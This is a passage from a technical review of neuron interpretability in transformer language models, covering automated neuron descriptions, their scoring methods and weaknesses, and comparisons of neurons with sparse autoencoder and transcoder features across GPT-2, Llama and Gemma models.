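Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study may avoid the BERT problem. They looked at "next-token neurons", whose output vectors have a large dot product with the embedding of one particular token. They expected these neurons to behave more consistently than ordinary ones, because each should help predict its token in any context. They also took their prompts from the Pile, which combines smaller datasets, including books, code and academic writing.

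For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. Each of the 50 prompt sets they report on drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and the average was 4.3. This is good evidence that the top prompts did not all come from one narrow corpus, unlike those in the separate rankings for BERT neuron 221.

Choosing neurons by their output vectors is the stronger part of the reply, because it predicts what the top prompts should have in common before anyone reads them. But the researchers selected only 40 neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, about 0.8% of the neurons in those layers. They compared these with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, not with random directions, and they scored descriptions of the attention heads that activate the neurons.

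Even in a mixed corpus, a neuron's top prompts can all come from one source. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with the Pile if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. *NeuronScope* pools chat logs and web text, so it could have the same problem. Ranking prompts separately within each source would avoid this. A next-token neuron for "only" should then have top prompts that continue with "only" in every part of the Pile where the word is common.

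## Descriptions of neurons tested as predictions

If a description of a neuron is correct, new passages that fit it should activate the neuron, and other passages should not. The experts in 2021 did not check their descriptions this way, and doing so by hand for a whole model would take years. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used language models both to write the descriptions and to check them.

### A language model as annotator

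Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. Many researchers have since adopted or extended the method, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on short excerpts from its training text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
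2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to each token, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the activation at each token of other excerpts on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the description's score.

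Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that there were 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and that five were shown to GPT-4. The full set of excerpts comes to about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million in the 2021 study.

For true activations a and predictions p, with averages ā and p̄, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

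Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 4 get a perfect score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Predictions of 5, 0, 0 and 10 score 0.87, because the first should be 0.

### Low scores for most neurons

The descriptions scored 0.151 on average, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly. It found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but says most of these are not very interesting.

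The well-described neurons are mostly in the lower layers. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest scores, which range from 0.83 to 0.98, came from the first few layers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that average scores fall with depth. Scores also fall sharply when the model under study is larger. The decline with depth fits the finding that lower layers respond mostly to wording, which is easier to describe.

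A neuron may score low because it has no describable pattern, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the simulator misapplied a good description. OpenAI reported that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and were also better simulators, so some of the low scores reflect the limits of GPT-4.

Scores also depend on the test excerpts. The published scores used a mixture of random text and the excerpts that most strongly activated the neuron. Scores on random text alone were lower. Atkinson and Feucht point out that neurons are rarely active, so a random sample contains few activations to predict, and that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers all its activations.

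Directions that are not single neurons can also score highly. In layer 10, Bills and colleagues started from random directions and adjusted each one to fit the simulator's predictions, writing new descriptions as they went. These directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A search for a direction that fits a description can therefore succeed whether or not the model uses that direction.

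Results from Lee and colleagues give a reason to treat even moderately good scores with caution. They picked neurons with a published score above 0.35, had GPT-4 describe them again and scored the new descriptions with a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5. The new scores averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because neurons picked at random from the model averaged 0.12, not far below the original 0.151. Some of the selected neurons had probably exceeded 0.35 by luck.

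People who rated descriptions of neurons from this group were much more positive. Five of the researchers looked at the neurons' activations in an online viewer and rated how far they agreed that GPT-4's description was good. The average rating was about 4.4 out of 5, where 4 means "agree". A description can therefore look right to someone reading the texts that activate a neuron and still predict its activations poorly on other texts.

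### Errors in the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions were as accurate as their scores suggested. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the model's neurons, and collected two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fit the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% to be valid and excluded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

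They then calculated

precision = matching phrases that activate the neuron / all matching phrases

recall = matching phrases that activate the neuron / all phrases that activate the neuron

On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a neuron's description activated it (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the description (recall). The harmonic mean of the two measures, called F1, averaged 0.56.

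These descriptions still contain information about their neurons, because the F1 was 0.00 when the researchers paired them with random neurons. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the others (0.62). The recall figure may overstate how well the descriptions work, since the test included sentences written to match them, and such sentences would be much rarer in ordinary text.

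The F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so among these neurons, those with higher scores did not have more accurate descriptions. But all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and the two measures might well agree better across the whole model, where scores vary more.

Some descriptions are wrong even though the neuron responds to a consistent pattern. The "days of the week" neuron also responds to "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", and the days it misses don't follow "on". Something like "what comes after 'on'" may be a more accurate description. Another neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes", responds about equally to big ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced "negligible" with "drastic" and "minor" with "major", the activations hardly changed. They found at least six neurons that respond to the opposite of their descriptions among the 100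 they inspected. Five excerpts that all mention small changes can't show whether a neuron responds to smallness or to size in general.

Other descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that such descriptions might be better written in a programming language.

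They also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions do better together. They trained a linear classifier to recognize the described pattern from the activations of either these neurons or randomly chosen ones:

| Neurons in the classifier | F1, neurons with similar descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

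With 16 neurons, the descriptions hardly matter. Information about a typical pattern seems to be spread so widely that a small random sample of neurons contains most of the information in the best-described ones.

### How a wrong description can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues used their imaginary "2000" neuron, with its description "years 2000 and 2001", to explain how a high score and a low precision can go together. The score is based on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The error can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a share n of all excerpts do, the probability is

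1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, this probability is about 0.5%, so the wrong description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. In the precision test, half the sentences would contain "2001", so the precision would be 0.5.

A description can also have a high correlation score despite low recall, because a few high activations outweigh many low ones. Suppose the ten excerpts have 640 tokens in total. Five tokens, one in each top excerpt, have an activation of 10, and the simulator predicts these exactly. Another 64 tokens have an activation of 1, and the simulator predicts 0 for them. The score is still about 0.95, although the description accounts for only five of the 69 tokens that activate the neuron. On random excerpts that contain only the weak activations, the simulator would predict 0 throughout, so there would be no correlation.

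The choice of texts seems to be a larger problem than the correlation formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compared 17 ways of scoring descriptions on units of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL with a known correct description. On a measure where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation came first for both models, with more than 0.99, while correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs came 15th, with 0.67 and 0.77. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly objects in a post about autoencoder features that random texts rarely expose a description that is too broad, and that the problem grows as features become rarer and more specific.

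### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts to test whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons. They grouped neurons whose descriptions mention the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. These groups cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the model's total. For each concept, they wrote prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Canada is", and checked whether copying some neurons' activations from another prompt changed the answer to the other prompt's. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

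The researchers selected neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of a description that mentions the concept, or by how much more strongly each neuron responded to the concept's tokens than to other tokens. They varied the share of neurons they swapped from 1% to 100%. On most tasks, swapping neurons selected by description changed the answer about as rarely as swapping random ones. Selecting by description did better than random only for numbers, and even there it did much worse than selecting by activations. The activation method had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. Still, its results show that some neurons carry the information and that selecting by description misses them.

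Even the neurons that best tracked the concept had an effect only in large groups. In the first layer, the top 20%, or 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and upper layers, the researchers saw an effect only when they swapped activations in several consecutive layers. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer, though each neuron may make a small contribution.

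Bills and colleagues had proposed a way to measure such small contributions, called ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D(simulated) is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations, and D(average) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. A description scores 1 if the simulator's predictions leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because it took less computation, and found that it was a reasonable substitute. Because the ablation score is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a neuron with almost no influence on the output can still have a score of 1.

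### Trimming and replacing words

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) turned the texts that trigger each neuron into explicit rules, to avoid the vagueness of descriptions in words. The study used a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model's non-linearity, SoLU, makes it less likely that many neurons are active at once, which should make them easier to interpret than neurons in an ordinary model.

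For each neuron, the method starts from ten of its 20 strongest texts and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and keep only as much of the text before it as the neuron needs to reach half that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with a blank and measure how far the activation falls, to see which tokens matter.
3. Have a small language model suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that leave at least half the activation.
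4. Combine the results into a graph of tokens and the contexts they need.

One graph describes a neuron that responds to "except" after certain words, such as "everyone". The trimming never removes the token where the activation peaks, so it avoids the main weakness of the 2021 word-removal test.

The researchers then used the graphs to predict where each neuron would exceed half of its maximum activation in the other ten texts. They compared the predictions with those of a simple table that lists which tokens have activated the neuron and ignores context. Precision is again the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall the share of actual activations that the graph predicts:

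| Layer | Precision of graph | Recall of graph | F1 of graph | F1 of token table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs work fairly well in the first two layers and then lose accuracy. Foote and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers' more abstract patterns, which exact words can't capture. They also found that neurons in higher layers need more of the preceding text to become active. This is evidence of a shift from single words to context, though the context may consist of particular words. One neuron in the fifth layer becomes active only if the text contains "category: reptiles" and, somewhere before it, the fragment "idae", which ends the scientific names of animal families.

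Even in the last layer, 81% of strong activations fall on tokens that the token table had recorded from the other ten texts, but only 20% of the activations predicted from the table occur. Upper-layer neurons in this model thus still tend to respond at tokens recorded in the table, and the context determines when.

Some graphs revealed patterns that a reader could easily miss. One neuron responds to many different tokens as long as they are part of a sequence that has already appeared in the text, so the texts that trigger it need not share any words or topic. Another graph has three separate parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

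The test texts for each neuron all came from the 20 that activated it most strongly, so the accuracy figures don't show how well a graph predicts weaker activations or how often it would wrongly predict an activation in ordinary text.

### Descriptions for a larger model

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, applied the approach of Bills and colleagues to all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using excerpts from chat logs and web pages. Because the model is gated, they described each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately. The two descriptions are often related. For example, one neuron's most positive activations occur in texts with phrases such as "the east coast", and its most negative in texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

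Their main improvement was to generate 25 candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. Scores can vary widely between candidates for the same neuron. The top texts for one neuron near the end of the model include a notice to shareholders, a Russian message about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. An annotator in 2021 might have recorded the first as a semantic pattern, but it predicts almost nothing, and the description that predicts well is about spelling.

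On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, while a human expert's scored 0.55. This reverses the result from 2023, but the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron. The expert also needed 3.6 minutes for each neuron, so describing the whole model would take more than 27,000 hours.

The average score of 0.61 can't be compared directly with 0.151 because the tests differ too much. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, and they had trained their simulator for the task. When they scored the same 100 descriptions with an untrained simulator, the average fell to 0.38. They warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a related oddity with autoencoder features.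 The labels they used as correct answers scored 0.43, slightly less than some of the descriptions from models they had trained to imitate those labels.

As a control, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also scored descriptions based on random examples. For neurons that respond to text, these descriptions scored 0.15, compared with 0.24 for descriptions based on top examples. Part of a simulation score may therefore have little to do with a neuron's strongest inputs.

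The trend across layers also differed from that in GPT-2 XL. Average scores in Llama fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. A rise in scores is not evidence that neurons respond more to meaning, since a neuron that responds to "ab" can score as highly as one that responds to a topic.

Choi and colleagues accept that their scores give little information about weaker activations. When they used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found that some neurons labelled as being about the Bible were active in unrelated text. They concluded that descriptions need to be tested for precision, including on related contexts where the neuron should stay inactive.

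More recent work has not settled on such a test. *NeuronScope* still uses the correlation between predicted and true activations as its score. Avrahamy and colleagues tested descriptions on newly written sentences, and also had a language model choose the better of two descriptions for a text that strongly activates the neuron. They instructed the model not to penalize a description for covering themes that don't appear in the text. This gives an advantage to descriptions that list many themes, and a wrong addition such as "2001" would not be penalized.

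## Repeats on recent models and comparison with learned features

Automated descriptions can cover a whole model, but they replace the human experts who read the prefixes in the 2021 study. Ye and colleagues came closer to repeating that study, with a human reader and a newer model. The reader also examined features from a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, which many researchers now use instead of neurons.

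### Fifty neurons from Gemma 2 2B

Ye and colleagues randomly chose 50 neurons from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. For each neuron, they took the ten passages that activated it most in 200 million tokens of web text. One of the researchers labelled the neuron "superficial" if it responded to a surface pattern such as a particular word, "conceptual" if it responded to a topic or another idea that spans several tokens, and "uninterpretable" if there was no clear pattern.

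The same person labelled 50 autoencoder features, 50 transcoder features and 50 "top-k" neurons. The top-k version keeps only the ten largest activations in the layer at each token and sets the rest to zero. All 200 sets of passages were shown in random order, with their sources hidden. In a separate task, an annotator guessed which source each set came from.

| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Source guessed correctly |
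|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 86% |
| Top-k neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 28% |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 | 13% |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 | 18% |

The annotator found a pattern in 14 of the 50 neurons, or 28%. One responds to the word "now" and another to anything about the coast. One of the top-k neurons labelled uninterpretable activated strongly in passages about political loyalty, migration to Britain and the public reception of Einstein's theory.

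Autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Transcoder features did better, with patterns in 27 of 50. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 100. But most of the advantage comes from superficial features, and the number of conceptual features is nearly the same for all four sources.

With four sources, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the annotator could clearly recognize plain neurons. The annotator recognized them by the size and spread of their activations, not by the content of the passages, so their labels may not have been truly blind. The effect was probably small, because the annotator could hardly recognize top-k neurons and still found a pattern in only 18 of 50 of them.

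### Why 100% and 28% are different measurements

The experts who worked with Geva and colleagues found a pattern in all 160 rows. The newer study's sample was small, so the true share there could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, but even the top of that range is far below the earlier result. The two studies differ in at least six ways, so the gap doesn't show that neurons have become harder to interpret.

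The standard for a pattern probably matters most. In 2021, a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes, whereas the Gemma annotator needed to see a clear pattern and could reject the neuron. A row with three prefixes about television and 22 unrelated ones would have counted as interpretable in 2021 but could easily have been labeled "uninterpretable" in 2025.

The number of texts also matters, though less. Suppose a pattern occurs in five of a row's 25 prefixes, about the average in 2021. A random ten of those prefixes would have a 30% chance of including at least three with the pattern. If each row had 3.6 independent patterns of this size, about 72% of rows would still have at least one that occurred in three or more of the ten. Reading fewer texts therefore can't explain most of the gap on its own.

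A third difference is the corpus. The 2021 prefixes came from Wikipedia, which was also the model's only training text and contains many stock phrases. The Gemma passages came from a general collection of web pages, where wording is more varied.

The 2021 sample also covered more layers, with ten rows from each of 16, while the newer one came from a single middle layer. Middle layers may be unusually hard to describe, since Choi and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B dip there.

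Gemma 2 2B is also roughly ten times larger than the 2021 model and splits rarer words into fragments. Size alone may not matter much. In the Pythia family, Ye and colleagues found that an automatic interpretability score for neurons fell only slightly, from 0.727 in the model with the narrowest feed-forward layers to 0.693 in the one with the widest.

Gemma 2 has gated layers, so its neurons can have strong activations of either sign. The annotator saw only passages with positive activations, so a neuron with a clear pattern among its most negative activations but not its most positive ones would have counted as uninterpretable.

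Most of these differences could be tested separately. In the simplest experiment, people would read the same Gemma neurons under both sets of rules, with 10 and with 25 texts. Researchers could also rank Wikipedia prefixes instead of web passages, add the most negative activations and sample every layer. Isolating the effect of gating would be harder because it would require two models trained in the same way that differ only in gating.

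### Earlier ratings by people

An earlier experiment did change just one part of the design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compared ordinary transformers with ones that used SoLU, the non-linearity in the model that Foote and colleagues later studied. SoLU multiplies each number by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large numbers therefore suppress smaller ones in the same layer. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but one spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter. This should make the model more likely to give a pattern its own neuron.

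In blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activates 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, although the gain from SoLU was smaller in the largest models. The 35% is close to the 28% for Gemma, and both studies required a clear pattern rather than a minimum number of texts. This supports the idea that much of the fall from 100% comes from the change in standard. The 60% also shows that the layer's design alone can have a large effect on the share of neurons people can interpret.

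SoLU by itself made the models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller, and Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalization step. This step can enlarge small activations again, so the model may still use patterns spread thinly over many neurons. A person reading only the texts that activate each neuron most would miss those patterns.

They also summarized what neurons respond to at different depths. Early neurons often combine the tokens of a multi-token word or respond to tokens in a particular language. Middle layers have more abstract features, and neurons in the late layers turn abstract concepts back into tokens. This adds a third stage, a return to wording, to the 2021 account, in which layers respond first to wording and then to meaning.

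In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders that split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 learned features, and a blinded rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. The Gemma study found no such advantage for autoencoder features. One possible reason is that its autoencoder decomposed the feed-forward layer's output, whereas Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons' activations. The models also differed greatly in size.

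### Automatic scores beside a random model

Ye and colleagues also scored neurons and learned features automatically. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a description from activating texts, then used it to judge which of 14 other texts activated the neuron or feature. Exactly two of the 14 did, and the score is the share of correct judgements. The results for the middle layers of two models were:

| Source | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
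|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Top-k neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | – |
| Neurons, randomly initialized model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

These scores are worse than they look, because a judge who called every text inactive would get 12 of 14 right, or 0.86, and one who picked two texts at random as active would average 0.755. Neurons in both models score below both baselines. In Gemma, GPT-4o was wrong about four of the 14 texts on average. At most two of these errors can be missed activations, so on average it predicted activations in at least about two texts that had none.

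The random model is therefore a better reference point than 0.5. Gemma's neurons scored only 0.031 above it and Llama's 0.095 above it, while the paper gives margins of error of about 0.25 for most of these scores. By this measure, training made little difference to how well a description predicts a neuron's activations. The top-k neurons' improvement over plain neurons is more encouraging, since ignoring weak activations brought scores to within 0.01 of those for autoencoder features in both models. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions work best for strong activations.

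### Rows in multilingual models

Two studies applied the 2021 view of rows as detectors to XGLM, a family of multilingual models. *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (2023) recorded the 10 or 100 most active rows in each layer for each Czech or English prefix, then counted how many of these rows appeared for both languages. *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behaviour in LLMs* (2024) concluded that rows in early layers respond to shallow features and are multilingual, while rows near the output are specific to one language.

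A row that responds to wording can still work in several languages, because languages share punctuation, digits, names and many word fragments. The finding about the top layers is harder to fit into the 2021 account, because a row that responded only to a topic should respond to it in Czech as well as in English. Rows that are active in just one language must depend at least partly on the language itself, perhaps because the model is about to choose a word in it. The 2021 study couldn't have detected this, since its model had learned only English. Translated sentences would be a good way to test whether a row responds to meaning or wording, because a translation keeps the topic and changes almost all the words.

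### Two directions in each gated neuron

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common in Gemma 3 4B, and that the gate is usually open for both. Strong positive activations should then depend on the sum of the neuron's linear row k and gate row g, and strong negative ones on the difference. For 300 neurons from three layers, the input directions that would strengthen these activations fastest roughly matched this prediction on average.

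If the rows k and g have the same length, their sum and difference are perpendicular, because (k + g)·(k − g) = |k|² − |g|². The positive and negative activations of one neuron can then be as unrelated as those of two separate neurons. The Gemma 2 study counts each gated neuron once and interprets only its positive activations, so it leaves out half of what there is to interpret.

### Strong activations and the rest of the range

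Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features in a sorting test. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, then asked which of the two neurons a new excerpt belonged to. They ran 500 trials per setting and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

With the ten most strongly activating excerpts, neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features. The researchers then divided each neuron's activating excerpts into ten groups by strength and drew one from each. Accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. Neurons therefore seem to be least consistent at weaker activations, which a list of top texts leaves out.

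The good result for the strongest excerpts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron passes if its top excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble another neuron's. The BERT experiment found the same kind of resemblance for random directions, so the sorting test should include random directions as a control. A language model also did the sorting instead of people, and it might rely on some regularity that a person would not notice or care about.

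Another result gives a separate reason to focus on strong activations. The researchers kept only the few dozen strongest activations in a layer at each token, set the rest to zero, and then trained a linear correction for the layer's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the layers. Without the correction, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders, so the result depends partly on the correction.

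"Strong" has a much looser meaning here than in 2021, when experts read 25 strong activations for each row. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 if the two signs are counted separately. If the 64 strongest at each token count as strong, the average one of these 20,480 would qualify at about 0.3% of tokens, or about 300,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens.

### Word pairs

Neurons and transcoder features also differ in how specific they are. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that neurons in early layers respond to compound terms such as "social security" but also to many unrelated word sequences. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 word pairs from web text and included newer models. For each pair, they looked for the neuron or feature that best separated texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words.

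The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen text with the word pair has a higher activation than one without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.891 for the best single neuron, 0.991 for a combination of eight neurons and 0.988 for the best single transcoder feature. One transcoder feature thus separated the texts about as well as eight neurons combined, as one would expect if several neurons jointly detect each word pair.

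Even a high AUC can hide a poor detector. The researchers also checked whether the text that most activated the chosen neuron or feature, in a large sample of web pages, contained the word pair:

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

For Gemma, none of the 1,500 chosen neurons had its word pair in its top text. Someone reading that text would have had no reason to connect the neuron with "social security". But the advantage of transcoders depends heavily on how researchers train them. A second transcoder for Qwen had a similar AUC, but its features matched the pair only 2.6% of the time.

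Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. The chosen neurons in these small networks had the word pair in their top text 20.1% of the time. This fits the OPT study's suggestion that a model needs many neurons before it can dedicate some of them to specific word sequences.

On 113 tasks testing broader properties, such as sentiment, topic or programming language, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in all eight models tested. This is weak evidence of what a neuron detects, because the tasks measure only whether its activation separates two sets of texts. The word pairs show that a neuron that separates two sets can respond most strongly to something else.

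### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both have high cosine similarity with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. For most comparisons they used thresholds of 0.6 or 0.7, far above what random vectors would reach.

Neuron features are active much more often than other features. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, about two-thirds of the way up the model, they made up 8.9% of all features but 63.8% of all activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. The share also varies with depth, as these averages for the stricter threshold of 0.7 show:

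| Model | Share of activations, lower half | Share of activations, upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

The upper half had the larger share for 11 of the 13 transcoders tested, and the share exceeded 50% for seven. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy. This would fit the word-pair results, but it is harder to reconcile with the many clean token detectors in the lower layers of OPT.

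A transcoder feature can match a neuron simply because the layer's output is a sum over neurons, which makes copying the most active ones a good strategy whatever they respond to. A match therefore need not mean that the neuron stands for something meaningful, even though a transcoder has to describe the layer with few active features at a time. In a related experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary gated layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, without requiring that few neurons be active. By the same criterion, the new layer had copies of 72.6% of the original neurons.

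Ye and colleagues provide some direct evidence that neurons matching transcoder features are easier to interpret. They compared only output vectors, with a strict threshold of 0.9, and found a close match for 527 of the 9,216 neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. An annotator found a pattern in 23 of 50 features shared by the neurons and the transcoder, but only 9 of 50 neurons without a good match. If that difference holds up, a transcoder could help pick out the neurons most worth describing.

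The copies are also more selective than the originals. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, even counting only the neuron's stronger activations. The transcoder seems to keep the upper part of the neuron's activation range and drop much of the rest, which may be why its features did better in the sorting test when the excerpts came from the whole range.

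Features that don't match a neuron are less reliable. When the researchers trained the same kind of transcoder twice from different random starting points, most features that appeared both times were neuron features. At a width of about 260,000 features, about 20,400 recurred, and 12,600 of these matched a neuron. The result depends on the training method. Another type of transcoder had about 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 neuron features. The first result is still evidence against the assumption that learned features are always closer to the model's own units than neurons are.

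### Groups of texts within one neuron

A polysemantic neuron may still respond to a small number of distinct things. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the example of neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, whose strong activations include "red", "transparent", "display", "visible" and "redirect". When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active along with one that responds to colours and another that responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of the three identifies the colour red on its own, but together they narrow down the meaning.

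One transcoder feature that responds only to "red" has an output vector close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors. Its cosine similarity with the sum is 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. In this case, the layer uses a few neurons to represent a pattern that the transcoder represents with one feature.

To find out how common such groups are, the researchers took 50 random neurons from the same layer and up to 4,096 strong activations of each. They sorted each neuron's activations into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active. They then gave a language model examples from two of a neuron's groups and asked it to assign a new example to one of them. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they gave it only the top texts of the four other neurons most closely tied to each group, it was still right 76% of the time.

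The clear differences between the groups don't establish that a neuron responds to a set of separate patterns. Sorting any varied collection of tokens by the activity of thousands of neurons would put similar contexts together, and a language model could probably tell the resulting groups apart. The researchers would need to repeat the test on tokens chosen without regard to the neuron. If those groups were equally easy to distinguish, the 93% would reflect the variety of the text rather than the structure of the neuron.

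Some neurons respond to position in a line rather than to a word or topic. The researchers broke passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and found neurons in layer 20 of the same model that are most active at a certain number of characters from the start of a line. Of the eight transcoder features with the clearest preference for a position, seven each behaved much like a single neuron. These neurons resemble the positional neurons in OPT, except that they track position in the line instead of in the whole text. A neuron's top passages alone would be unlikely to reveal this pattern.

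### Neurons that the model uses

These ratings and scores don't show whether the model uses a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* starts with something the model does and looks for the neurons responsible. One task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activations. If D is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, then

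faithfulness = (D(kept) − D(none)) / (D(all) − D(none))

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose D is 4 for the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons working normally. The faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they fixed the chosen neurons and left the rest alone. If the chosen neurons do all the work, the same ratio should now be close to 0.

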